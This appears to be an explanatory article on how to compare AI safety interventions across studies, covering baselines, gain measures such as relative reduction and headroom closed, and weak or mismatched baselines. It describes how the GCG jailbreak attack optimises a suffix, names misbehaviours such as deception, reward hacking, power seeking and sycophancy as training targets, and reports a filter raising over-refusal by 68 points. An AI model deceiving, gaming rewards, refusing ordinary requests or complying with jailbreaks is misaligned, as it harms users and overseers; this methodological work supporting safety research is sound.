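# Comparing AI safety interventions when each study reports its own baseline

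## What a reported safety gain is measured against

A safety intervention is a change that developers make to an AI model, or to the software around it, to make the model safer. It may be fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), a filter that blocks some requests or answers, or a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation). To test an intervention, researchers give the model a set of prompts before and after the change and measure its failure rate, which is the share of prompts on which it behaves unsafely. The gain they report is the fall in this rate. When the prompts are attacks, written to get a harmful answer from a model that would normally refuse, researchers call the failure rate the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that people routinely use attack success rates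 to claim that a mitigation improved safety, and argue that the rates often cannot support such claims.

In an invented study, A, an intervention cuts a model's failure rate from 60% to 20%. In a second invented study, B, a different intervention cuts a different model's failure rate from 15% to 4%. Study A has the larger gain, 40 percentage points against 11, but study B ends with the safer model, at least by its own count. Some other measures of the same gains rank B first. Each team also wrote its own prompts and decided for itself what counted as unsafe. Neither team made a mistake, but nobody can tell from these four numbers which intervention to use, because neither intervention has been tried on the other study's model.

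### The parts of a gain, in the order a study produces them

A team first chooses a target model, the model that will receive the intervention, and this choice affects the result. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested nine defences against jailbreaks (attacks that try to get around a model's safeguards). One was a simple filter that redacts words such as "bomb" and "kill" from incoming prompts. It lowered the average attack success rate by 16.8 points on six commercially hosted models and by 30.5 points on five open models that the team could run locally. The open models also faced four extra attacks, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference, but the filter's gain clearly can't be given as a single number.

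A study can use prompts for three purposes. The team builds the intervention from examples in a training set, then uses a validation set to choose among versions of it, such as different training recipes or different strengths of the same adjustment. A held-out set contains prompts used in neither step. Keeping these prompts separate matters because a team that tries twenty versions and keeps the best has probably kept one that was a little lucky on the validation prompts, and that luck will not carry over to new ones.

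*PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on a model's internal activations, used a validation set to choose the strength of each intervention, ruling out strengths that reduced capability or answer quality too much. It measured unsafe actions separately at the end. For two of the models, the untreated validation responses contained none of the events the intervention was meant to suppress (0 of 340), so the selection rule chose no suppressing intervention. But on the final prompts, under a stricter definition of the outcome, the same two untreated models acted unsafely 19 times in 800 and 8 times in 800.

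Papers do not use these names consistently. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that searches for safety training recipes and ranks them on a "held-out validation set". Because the system uses these prompts to choose the winning recipe, they are a validation set in the sense given above, and a gain on them is not yet a held-out result, even though the prompts may well be absent from the training data.

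The choice of prompts can even determine whether a study finds a safety gain. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) includes results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on GSM8k, a collection of school mathematics problems. After fine-tuning, the model's harmfulness rate was well below the original model's on one safety benchmark, SORRY-Bench, but above it on another, BeaverTails-Intent. The mathematics training was not meant to improve safety, but benchmarks could disagree in the same way about a safety intervention.

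The prompts then go through an evaluation set-up, which is everything used to get a score from a model: the prompt format, any system prompt, the sampling settings that control how random the model's answers are, the number of attempts allowed per prompt, and the judge, which decides whether a response counts as a failure. The judge may be a simple rule (such as whether the answer opens with a refusal), a trained classifier, another language model with written instructions, or a person. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that the judge's verdict, which a study records, is different from what the study is meant to measure, which is whether a response was actually harmful by some definition that an expert could apply.

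Running the untreated target model through all this gives the starting score, which is an estimate from a sample of prompts. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that fails on 75 of 150 prompts. The measured failure rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. That interval leaves out the further uncertainty from randomness in the model's answers and from real users whose requests look nothing like the test. Safety test sets typically have 100 to 500 prompts.

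After measuring the starting score, the team applies the intervention and runs the treated model through the same prompts and set-up to get a final score. The gain is the starting score minus the final score. Hong and colleagues define "defense gain" this way and compute it on matched prompts, comparing each prompt's result with the defence to the same prompt's result without it.

Subtracting the failure rate with an intervention from the baseline rate doesn't show whether the intervention made the model less useful. A model that refuses everything would have a failure rate of zero. In one set of experiments, a filter on the models' answers lowered the average attack success rate on the hosted models from 26.5% to 2.7%, the largest gain in that group. It also raised the rate of refusals on harmless multiple-choice questions, known as over-refusal, by 68 percentage points.

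### Two meanings of "baseline"

A baseline is whatever researchers measure a gain against. In safety papers, it is usually either the untreated target model or a comparator, which is a competing intervention that the team tests against its own. The first comparison shows whether the intervention helps, and the second shows whether it is better than the alternative.

In one sentence, Zheng and colleagues compare their system with both "the original backbones" (the untreated models) and "two strong, representative safety-alignment baselines". The baselines are A3, which automatically builds training data and tunes the training recipe, and MAGIC, which trains an attacker and a defender against each other. The attack success rates below are for two of their four target models on WildJailbreak, a public set of jailbreak prompts.

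| Version of the model | Ministral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 85.15% | 11.05% |
| After A3 | 20.35% | 4.55% |
| After MAGIC | 8.85% | 0.40% |
| After ReSI | 2.60% | 0.45% |

On Ministral, ReSI's gain is 82.55 points against the untreated model, 17.75 points against A3 and 6.25 points against MAGIC. All three figures are correct and come from the same final score. An abstract that gave only the first would leave readers with little idea of how much ReSI adds to existing methods. On Qwen, ReSI clearly improves on the untreated model, by 10.6 points, but it is no better than MAGIC on this test. MAGIC scored 0.05 points higher, which is too small a difference to mean anything.

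A large gain over the untreated model is weak evidence that an intervention is a good choice, since most serious alternatives may produce a similar gain. An intervention can also beat its comparator without improving the model, if the comparator made the model worse.

The word "baseline" is sometimes used for two other comparisons. Zheng and colleagues also compare their treated models with finished commercial systems such as GPT-5.6-Luna. This shows which model is safer on the test but very little about the intervention, because the commercial system differs from the treated model in almost every other way too. In jailbreak benchmarks, "baseline" often refers to the prompts. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, use it for the rate of unsafe responses to harmful requests before they are turned into attacks. That comparison uses the same model for both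 sets of prompts and involves no intervention.

### Sound inside one study, not comparable with another

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) is a good example of a sound comparison. The researchers trained three versions of one small reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, each with a different method (ES, ESPG or GRPO). They gave the original model and the three treated versions the same 200 held-out prompts, eight times each, with the same prompt format, sampling settings and limit on answer length. The original model failed on 15.44% of its responses, compared with 13.75% for ES, 9.94% for ESPG and 15.25% for GRPO. Only ESPG's improvement was statistically significant, at 5.5 points with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 7.6. The study also compares ESPG with ES directly, so it addresses both questions above.

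The comparison is fair because the four models share everything except the treatment. If the 200 prompts are unusually easy or the judge is strict, all four scores are affected similarly, although the judge can err more often on one model's answers than on another's. Subtracting one score from another therefore removes most of the study's peculiarities and leaves a reasonable estimate of the treatment's effect on this model, on prompts like these.

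Suppose study A's prompts were harder than study B's and its judge stricter. Each team's gain is still a fair account of its own experiment, but the difference between 40 points and 11 now mixes the effect of the interventions with the effects of the models, prompts and judges, and readers cannot separate them using the published figures alone. Hong and colleagues treat every result as belonging to a particular combination of model, attack, defence, prompt set and judge, and they count two results as directly comparable only when the components and the relevant settings match. By that standard, a test of two defences should differ only in the defence, but studies A and B differ in every component.

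Chouldechova and colleagues explain the same point with a hypothetical clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. Saying that the first number is larger only describes what happened in the trial. Calling the new treatment superior makes a claim about patients outside the trial, and about whether three-year survival is the right measure, given side effects and cost. If the researchers had instead compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old, adding more patients would not make the claim valid, because the two percentages would measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues think that no reasonable medical study would do this, but that published comparisons of attack success rates do the equivalent quite often.

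Even successive editions of one benchmark can fail the condition. The MLCommons benchmark reports a "resilience gap", the rise in unsafe responses when attacks replace plain requests. The average gap fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 to 7.57 points in version 1.0, where unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. This fall is not evidence that models became harder to jailbreak, because the two versions tested different models with different prompts, attacks and evaluators. The choice of models alone could change the average considerably. Within version 1.0, Maple and colleagues found a mean gap of about 21 points for the three smaller models, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it.

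Much smaller differences may matter too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports surprising variance in a model's safety results after seemingly inconsequential changes to the fine-tuning setup, so two teams that believe they ran the same experiment may have run different ones.

### Who compares gains across studies

Developers compare safety interventions when they choose a method. The careful way is to test the candidates under the same conditions. ReSI in effect automates this by starting every trial run from the same model and using the same validation prompts, so its ranking of candidate recipes does not depend on published gains. A developer without the computing budget for that has to guess from published papers. Buyers are in a similar position when they choose between models. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026)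 describes procurement claims that rest on differences of 5 to 20 points on a 100-point safety scale. It also finds that, for the safer models it tested, the score from a single run typically differed by 8.3 points from the ten-run average.

Researchers copy published scores for rival methods into the comparison tables of new papers, which takes much less work than rerunning those methods. Beyer and colleagues note that a fair comparison often requires retraining models and rerunning every rival method on one's own prompts and set-up. This can take a lot of compute, since one standard attack needs 256,000 passes through the model for each prompt.

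It is unclear how often safety researchers copy baseline scores from other papers, but the practice has been measured in machine translation. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) reviewed 769 papers and found that nearly 40% of those from 2019 and 2020 compared their results with scores taken from other papers, often without establishing that the scores were comparable. By changing only how they processed the text before scoring, they also raised one system's result on BLEU, the field's standard measure, from 25.5 to 27.8. That 2.3-point increase was larger than the 1.1-point gap between the top two systems on the same task.

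Reviewers add to the pressure because they want to see a new method compared with older ones. Marie and colleagues quote one who was suspicious of a translation paper because it left out BLEU. A table that includes the older methods can still mislead, even when its authors have run all the tests themselves. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), a note to the main results table says that one rival method, STAIR-DPO, uses a different base model from the others, Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Its final score can be listed with theirs, but anyone who calculates its gain by subtracting the score of a different untreated model will include any initial difference between the two models in that gain.

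## How the starting score changes the size of a gain

In the invented studies above, the failure rate fell from 60% to 20% in study A and from 15% to 4% in study B. Several formulas can turn such a pair of rates into one number, and all of them use the starting score. An error in that score, or an unusually bad starting model, can therefore change the reported gain even when the treated model stays the same.

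### Absolute reduction, relative reduction and odds ratio

Write f₀ for the starting failure rate and f₁ for the final one. The absolute reduction is the difference between them, in percentage points:

f₀ − f₁

The relative reduction is the same difference as a share of the starting rate:

(f₀ − f₁) / f₀

The odds ratio uses odds instead of rates. The odds of failure are the number of failures for each safe response, so a model that fails on 60% of prompts has odds of 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. The odds ratio is the starting odds divided by the final odds:

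[f₀ / (1 − f₀)] / [f₁ / (1 − f₁)]

A value of 1 means no change, and larger values mean a larger improvement.

Study A has an absolute reduction of 40 points, a relative reduction of 67% and an odds ratio of 6.0 (the odds of failure fell from 1.5 to 0.25). Study B has an absolute reduction of 11 points, a relative reduction of 73% and an odds ratio of 4.2. Study A is therefore ahead on absolute reduction and odds ratio, and Study B on relative reduction. A one-point fall adds the same amount to the absolute reduction anywhere on the scale. It adds more to the relative reduction when the model rarely failed to begin with, which helps Study B, and more to the odds ratio near either end of the scale.

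Even "relative" is ambiguous, because a team can count safe responses instead of failures. By that measure, study A improved far more, since its safe-response rate doubled from 40% to 80%, while study B's rose by only 13%, from 85% to 96%. The odds ratio avoids this problem because counting safe responses instead of failures only inverts it. However, people misread odds ratios. Study A's model fails a third as often as before, not a sixth as often, even though its odds ratio is 6.0.

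Suppose someone remeasures study A's untreated model with a sounder method and finds that it fails on 30% of the prompts, not 60%. The treated model still fails on 20%.

| | Starting rate | Final rate | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study A | 60% | 20% | 40 points | 67% | 6.0 |
| Study B | 15% | 4% | 11 points | 73% | 4.2 |
| Study A, start remeasured | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 33% | 1.7 |

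B is now ahead on every measure, although nobody has changed either intervention.

The same pattern holds for other numbers. If f₁ is fixed at any value between 0 and 1, the absolute reduction grows by one point for each point added to f₀. The relative reduction, 1 − f₁/f₀, also grows, because f₁/f₀ shrinks as f₀ rises. In the odds ratio, the final odds depend only on f₁ and don't change, while the starting odds, f₀/(1 − f₀), rise because the numerator grows and the denominator shrinks.

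The three measures rise at different speeds, though. With a final rate of 20%, raising the starting rate from 30% to 60% multiplies the absolute reduction by 4, the odds ratio by 3.5 and the relative reduction by 2. Raising the starting rate from 60% to 90% increases the relative reduction only from 67% to 78%, but the odds ratio from 6 to 36. A relative reduction is therefore fairly hard to inflate once the starting rate is well above the final one. If the final rate is zero, the relative reduction is 100% for any nonzero starting rate.

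A high baseline failure rate, f₀, makes the gain larger whatever the cause. If the team overestimated f₀, part of the gain is measurement error. If the untreated model really does fail that often, the gain is real, but some of its size comes from how many failures there were to fix, and another developer's model may have far fewer.

### Headroom closed

One response is to measure how much of the possible improvement an intervention achieved. Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported their results this way in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They worked with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and had Claude agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (caving in to a user's stated belief). For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed methods, trained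 a small open model with each one for about 30 minutes, and received a score on three to five public benchmarks.

For each benchmark, the score they optimised was built from this fraction:

headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained target model's measured score, and the optimum is a perfect score of 1. A result of 0 means the score did not change, 1 means it became perfect, and a negative value means the training lowered it. In its summary of the study, Anthropic calls this quantity the percentage of the "safety gap closed".

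When the score is the share of safe responses, headroom closed equals the relative reduction in the failure rate. The baseline is 1 − f₀ and the final score is 1 − f₁, so the numerator is (1 − f₁) − (1 − f₀) = f₀ − f₁ and the denominator is 1 − (1 − f₀) = f₀. Study A closed 67% of its headroom and study B closed 73%, but with the remeasured starting rate A closed 33%. The same algebra works for the benchmarks that grade how harmful or how well calibrated an answer is, with the distance from a perfect score in place of the failure rate.

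Dividing a gain by the headroom, the largest gain possible from the starting score, puts every result on a scale that ends at 100%. This makes results from different models look more comparable than they are, because the starting score still affects them.

The study then combines the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the product of their fractions. Chen and colleagues chose this so that the agents couldn't win by fixing only the easy benchmark, since a method that leaves any benchmark at or below its baseline scores zero overall. The sycophancy result shows how much the weakest benchmark can lower the combined score. The winning method closed 67.7% of the headroom on a test of biased feedback and 33.3% on a test built from personal dilemmas, but its combined score was 26%, which implies that it closed only about 8% on the third benchmark. A plain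 average of the three would be about 36%.

A geometric mean reduces the effect of an error in one baseline but doesn't eliminate it. If an incorrect starting score doubles the apparent headroom closed on one of three benchmarks, the combined figure rises by about 26%. A benchmark with a very small gain is more sensitive to such errors, because a slightly higher baseline could reduce both that gain and the combined score to zero.

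The winning methods' combined scores on the benchmarks they were optimised for ranged from 26% to 96%.

| Misbehaviour | Target model | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
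| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

The appendices give reasons to be careful about reading this table as a ranking of how well training fixes each problem, or of how safe the models ended up. The team considered a model for a given misbehaviour only if its score before training was between 0.05 and 0.9 on every benchmark. Among the models that qualified, it chose the one with "the most room to improve", which is why the targets differ from row to row.

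Choosing the lowest-scoring model is defensible. The team wanted to imitate the real task of fixing a fault that a model has, and there is little point in testing a fix for deception on an honest model. A larger distance to the optimum also makes the fraction more stable. But each row describes a model picked for doing badly, and a developer whose model starts with a higher score shouldn't expect to gain as many points. The lowest score also tends to be partly bad luck on the test prompts, so the baseline would be slightly too low unless the team measured it again.

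The starting scores are hard to find as numbers. Charts show those for the held-out benchmarks as bars, and an appendix that reproduces part of the agents' briefing lists a score of 0.577 for Llama-3.2-3B on RAGTruth, a test of whether answers stick to a supplied document. If that score is a safe-response rate, the model failed 42.3% of the time. If the winning method also closed 40% of the headroom there, as it did on the hallucination benchmarks overall, the failure rate fell by about 17 points, to roughly 25%.

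The same 40% could describe very different outcomes. A model that started at the study's upper limit, a score of 0.9, would go from 10% failures to 6%, while one that started at the lower limit would go from 95% to 57%. A higher percentage also doesn't guarantee a safer model. Closing 82% of the headroom from the lower limit leaves 17% failures, while closing 26% from the upper limit leaves about 7%. If the combined figure is a geometric mean, readers can't calculate the final failure rates from it and the starting scores, because many different sets of results produce the same mean.

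Headroom closed worked much better for ranking methods tried on one target model, which is how the agents used it. All the methods for deception, including those that human researchers had proposed, started from the same model and the same baselines. On a single benchmark with a fixed f₀, every formula in this section puts the methods in the same order, because each gives a better score as f₁ falls. In a separate experiment, the team had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5's best attempt closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released, and both percentages are measured from the same starting point.

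Chen and colleagues also ran the search on two larger models, and the best scores were 21.6% for GLM-4-32B and 38.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. Because each run has its own baseline, they describe the two results as "comparable in shape but not as absolute numbers".

### Performance gap recovered

A perfect score may be out of reach for any method, so some researchers replace the theoretical optimum with a measured one. *Weak-to-strong* research does this. It asks how well a strong model can learn from the labels of a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023) introduced the measure that the field still uses, performance gap recovered:

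(student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a measure that requires three training runs. Researchers train a small model on correct labels to get the weak teacher, train a large model on the teacher's labels to get the student, and train the large model on correct labels to get the ceiling. The formula has the same form as headroom closed, but the baseline is the teacher rather than the untreated student.

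In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine Claude agents. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. One task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on it and scored 0.23. The agents scored 0.97, so their student almost matched one trained on correct labels. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method then scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding.

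Both ends of this scale are measurements, so 100% stands for a score that a real model has reached. That is an advantage over an assumed optimum of 1, but an error in either measurement can distort the result. For a given student score below the ceiling, a lower teacher score raises the result, just as a higher f₀ raises a safety gain. A poorly trained ceiling model also raises the result.

In practice, the student's score changes when the teacher does. On standard language tasks, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* found that the recovered share rose with the teacher's size. A better teacher leaves a smaller gap to recover, but students also learned more from its better labels. Readers can therefore use the algebra to work out how a mismeasured baseline changes a result, but not to predict what happens when researchers use a different baseline model.

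The recovered share is unstable when the gap between teacher and ceiling is small. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) has a case with a fairly large gap, where the teacher scored 0.685, the ceiling 0.898 and the student 0.775 ± 0.009. The recovered share is 0.421 ± 0.042. Dividing by the gap of 0.213 made the uncertainty almost five times as large, even without counting any uncertainty in the teacher and ceiling scores.

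*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) reports school mathematics results in which one teacher scored 0.116 and the ceiling was 0.126, a gap of one percentage point. An uncertainty of 0.009 in the student's score would become an uncertainty of 0.9 in the share of that gap recovered, which is nearly the whole range from no recovery to full recovery.

On an ethics test in the same study, the teacher scored 0.894 and the ceiling was 0.865, so the denominator is negative. A student scoring 0.880 would be worse than its teacher, yet by the formula it would have recovered 48% of the gap. The paper calls the measure invalid in such cases and leaves the entry blank.

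Wen and colleagues avoided this by choosing two models with a substantial gap between them. That is good practice for the measurement, but like the choice of target models in the August study, it limits what the result implies for pairs that start closer together. When they tried another of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training infrastructure, the improvement was 0.5 points, within the noise. Readers would need to know the size of the gap in each experiment to compare that figure with 0.97.

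*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) computed the recovered share for several teachers, found the differences between them uninformative, and took the simplest option, relying on plain test accuracy for its main comparison.

### Models that rarely fail to begin with

A model that starts with a 2% failure rate can improve by at most 2 percentage points, a limit statisticians call a floor effect. Ranking interventions by absolute reduction therefore puts those tested on models with high failure rates at the top. A rule such as "adopt only what cuts failures by at least 10 points" would reject every intervention for a model that starts below 10%. The floor effect accounts for much of the difference between ReSI's gains of 82.55 points on Ministral and 10.6 points on Qwen, since the relative reductions are 97% and 96%.

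Relative reductions are unreliable when the starting failure rate is close to zero. An untreated model with a 2% failure rate on 200 prompts fails four times. If the treated model fails twice, the relative reduction is 50%, and if it fails six times, the relative reduction is −50%, though each result reflects a change in only two responses. When the untreated model never fails in the sample, as happened with two models on PRISM's validation prompts, the relative reduction is undefined because its formula divides by zero. An odds ratio also gives no usable estimate when either rate is zero.

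Chen and colleagues limit the starting score to 0.9 in their main experiments. With about 200 prompts and a starting score of 0.9, each response accounts for about 5% of the headroom, and its share would be larger at higher starting scores. The limit also means that their main results cover only models that fail at least 10% of the time on every benchmark in the set.

The team had the same floor problem when it combined scores for ten kinds of misbehaviour, measured by automated audits in which one model talks to the target and judges its conduct. A plain geometric mean would give zero to a method that improved nine kinds and left the tenth unchanged, even if the tenth had almost no room to improve. So the team averaged only over the kinds that improved and multiplied the result by the share that did. A method that achieves half the possible improvement on one kind and none on the other nine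 scores 5%.

Chen and colleagues say they changed the formula because the untrained models were already close to the safe end on most of the ten. That doesn't fit the two open models very well, since their average audit scores were 6.20 and 6.54 on a scale from 1 (safest) to 10. It may better fit the early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which the team put through the same kind of search. Because the formula changed, the 21.6% and 38.7% for the open models aren't on the same scale as the percentages in the table above.

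### Which measure suits which decision

A developer deciding which treated model to release first needs to know the final failure rate, along with over-refusal and any other drawbacks. How far the rate fell doesn't matter for this decision. If the models in studies A and B had faced the same test, B's 4% failure rate would be better than A's 20%, however large A's gain was.

The absolute reduction is the natural choice for estimating how much harm an intervention prevents on a particular model. Over 100,000 requests like those in its test, study A's intervention would prevent about 40,000 unsafe responses by the original measurement and 10,000 by the corrected one. Calculating these numbers from a relative reduction also requires the starting rate.

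Predicting the effect on a new model is harder, because it requires an assumption about which measure of the gain will carry over. Suppose that a third model fails on 30% of prompts, and take both studies' original figures at face value. The predicted final rates are:

| What carries over | With A's intervention | With B's intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute reduction | −10% | 19% |
| Relative reduction | 10% | 8% |
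| Odds ratio | 6.7% | 9.2% |

The negative rate is impossible, which is a good reason not to apply one model's absolute reduction to another. The other two rows give possible rates, but a different intervention comes out better in each. An odds ratio always yields a rate between 0 and 100%, and a relative reduction is easier to explain, but only tests on several models can provide evidence that either measure of the effect stays constant across models.

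Headroom closed and performance gap recovered work well for reporting progress on a fixed problem, where the ends of the scale stay the same and the gap between them is large. Performance gap recovered is better when a perfect score is unrealistic and researchers can train a model whose score is a credible ceiling.

A study should report its starting and final rates alongside whichever gain it uses. A relative reduction of 67% could be a fall from 60% to 20% or from 6% to 2%, and the first model still fails on one prompt in five. With both rates, readers can calculate any of the three simple measures. A bad starting measurement also can't distort the final rate, which stayed at 20% in study A when the starting rate halved. But like the gain, the final rate still depends on the study's own prompts and judge.

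## Why a study's baseline can be weaker than it should be

Remeasuring study A's untreated model cut the study's gain from 40 points to 10, although the intervention stayed the same. Real studies can also start from an inflated failure rate, because a team may run the untreated model under unsuitable settings or pick a model that fails unusually often. If the baseline is a comparator, the team may use an old or faulty version of it, or spend far less time on it than on the new intervention.

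### Running the two models under different settings

Beyer and colleagues measured how much ordinary implementation choices can change an attack success rate. They used GCG, an automated attack that adds a string of characters to a harmful request. GCG changes the string step by step to make the model more likely to open its answer with a set phrase of agreement. They ran 250 steps for each of 100 harmful requests against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and counted an attack as successful if the string from any step produced a harmful answer. Their reference set-up used Meta's recommended chat template (the markup that shows the model where each message begins), 16-bit weights and a strict filter that rejects strings no user could send. Each of the other rows changes one detail of this set-up.

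| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Reference | 77% |
| Hugging Face's default chat template | 85% |
| The filter from a widely used version of GCG | 78% |
| Filter that allows non-ASCII characters | 73% |
| Weights stored in 8 bits to save memory | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

Beyer and colleagues describe all of these as genuine attempts at a good set-up. The same attack on the same model succeeded between 71% and 85% of the time with a system prompt, and 47% of the time without one. Each of the rates with a system prompt has a margin of error of 7 to 9 points because there were only 100 requests, so some of the spread among them may be due to chance. The drop to 47% is much too large to be due to chance.

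This spread enters a gain when a team runs the untreated and treated models differently. Write f₀(s) for the untreated model's failure rate under set-up s, and f₁(t) for the treated model's rate under set-up t. The reported absolute reduction is f₀(s) − f₁(t), which is the sum of two parts:

[f₀(t) − f₁(t)] + [f₀(s) − f₀(t)]

The first bracket is the effect of the intervention when both models run under the same set-up. The second is the effect of the change in set-up on an untreated model. If a team ran the untreated model with Hugging Face's template and the treated model with 8-bit weights, the second bracket could be about 14 points. If it ran the treated model without a system prompt instead, the second bracket would be 38 points. An intervention that did nothing would then appear to have a relative reduction of 45% and an odds ratio of 6.4, which is higher than study A's.

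The mismatch can also hide a real benefit. Suppose an intervention lowers the failure rate from 77% to 50% with the system prompt in place. If the team measured the untreated model without that prompt, it would get 47% and conclude that the intervention had made the model slightly worse.

Teams can easily end up with mismatched set-ups, for example by copying a starting score from another paper or by loading the treated model in 8 bits to fit it on their hardware. Following one rule for every model doesn't solve the problem either. Beyer and colleagues included the run without a system prompt to show why researchers should follow developers' instructions to use one, but the recommended practice for Llama 2, an older model, is to leave it out. If the intervention is a safety system prompt, comparing it with no system prompt mixes the effect of its wording with the effect of having any system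 prompt. A third run with an ordinary system prompt would separate the two effects.

Some mistakes in running an attack are hard to notice. Llama 2 starts each reply with a special blank token, so GCG has to include that token in the opening it tries to make the model produce. When Beyer and colleagues left it out, the attack succeeded on 63% of requests after 250 steps, compared with 91% when they included it. Software often removes such blanks when it turns tokens into text, so a researcher reading the answers wouldn't see the mistake. If it affected only the treated model, a useless intervention could seem to prevent 28 failures in every 100 attacks. Outside safety research, some papers on reasoning have also under-reported their baseline scores.

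### Choosing a target model that fails often

An accurate starting score can still come from an unusual model. Chen and colleagues, for example, chose the models with the most room to improve, which suited their purpose of fixing faults that models really have. Their minimum starting score of 0.05 excluded models that may simply lack the ability to do the task, a problem that safety training would not be expected to fix.

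Experiments on vulnerable models also need far fewer prompts. Suppose an intervention halves the failure rate, and a team wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. By a standard calculation, the team needs about 40 prompts for each version of the model if the untreated version fails 60% of the time, and about 1,500 if it fails 3% of the time.

Ranking interventions by absolute reductions favours those tested on models that fail often, because of the floor effect. Ranking by relative reductions, or headroom closed, may not remove this bias, because the models can also fail in different ways. A model with little safety training may fail in ways that almost any safety training would correct. If another developer has already fixed those failures in its own model, only the harder ones are left, and the same intervention may remove a smaller share of them.

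Claude Sonnet 5's training data closed 65% of the gap for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. That version had received some initial training with alignment-relevant data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The result is impressive for a dataset of only about 2,400 examples, but it is an estimate of what the data adds to an unfinished model. It is only weak evidence that the same examples would improve the released version, which closed more of the gap without them.

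For each kind of misbehaviour, Chen and colleagues also tested a leading method on a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large as the original target. The improvement on the held-out benchmark persisted in all ten cases. This makes it less likely that the methods work only on the models chosen for them, but the ten results still don't form a ranking.

Picking the worst performer from several models can overstate its failure rate by several percentage points, because its result may partly reflect bad luck. Suppose that five models each have a true failure rate of 50% and that a team tests each one on a different set of 200 prompts. On average, the worst-looking model would seem to fail about 54% of the time. An intervention that did nothing could then appear to reduce the failure rate by four points when the team retested that model on new prompts. The error would usually be smaller in the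 August study, which averaged over several benchmarks and probably had real differences between its candidate models. Choosing prompts because the model fails on them can have the same effect.

### Comparing against a broken, untuned or outdated method

Information retrieval, the study of search systems, had trouble with weak baselines well before language models. In *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) looked at about a decade of published results on standard test collections. Dozens of experiments reported improvements, often statistically significant, but they found little evidence that search systems had improved over the period. The baselines were generally weak, so each paper could report a gain without beating the best earlier systems.

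The standard way to train a language model to reason has two stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate worked solutions, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for reaching correct answers by itself. Several newer "mixed-policy" methods combine the two stages, and the papers introducing them report better results on mathematics. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that many of these papers had compared their methods with a faulty version of supervised fine-tuning.

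The more damaging bug was in DeepSpeed, a software library for training large models. A batch of training examples is often too large for a graphics processor's memory, so the software splits it into parts, calculates a correction to the model from each, and adds the corrections together before updating the model. To save more memory, DeepSpeed can keep the optimiser, the component that makes the update, on the computer's ordinary processor. In that mode, it copied across only the correction from the first part, so the rest of the batch had no effect on the update. Training continued without an error message.

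The other bug was in OpenRLHF, a training framework built on DeepSpeed, and in some similar tools. The software averaged the model's error within each part of a batch and then averaged those averages, when it should have averaged over every token in the batch. If one part has 100 answer tokens and another has 900, each part gets half the weight, so a token in the short part counts nine times as much as one in the long part. The method came from code for pretraining, where the parts have equal lengths and the mistake makes no difference.

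Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times with each combination of fixes and averaged its scores on six benchmarks, where higher is better.

| Supervised fine-tuning | Average score |
|---|---|
| With both bugs | 48.3 |
| Averaging bug fixed | 49.1 |
| Optimiser bug fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| Separate training framework, verl | 53.8 |

The bugs lowered the baseline by 5.7 points, nearly all of it from the optimiser. The corrected baseline closely matches the result from verl, which has independent code, and this is good evidence that the fixes are right. The mixed-policy methods ran in verl and avoided the DeepSpeed bug, so the bug lowered only the baseline. One of the five papers also took its baseline scores from an earlier paper, so its baseline was too low as well.

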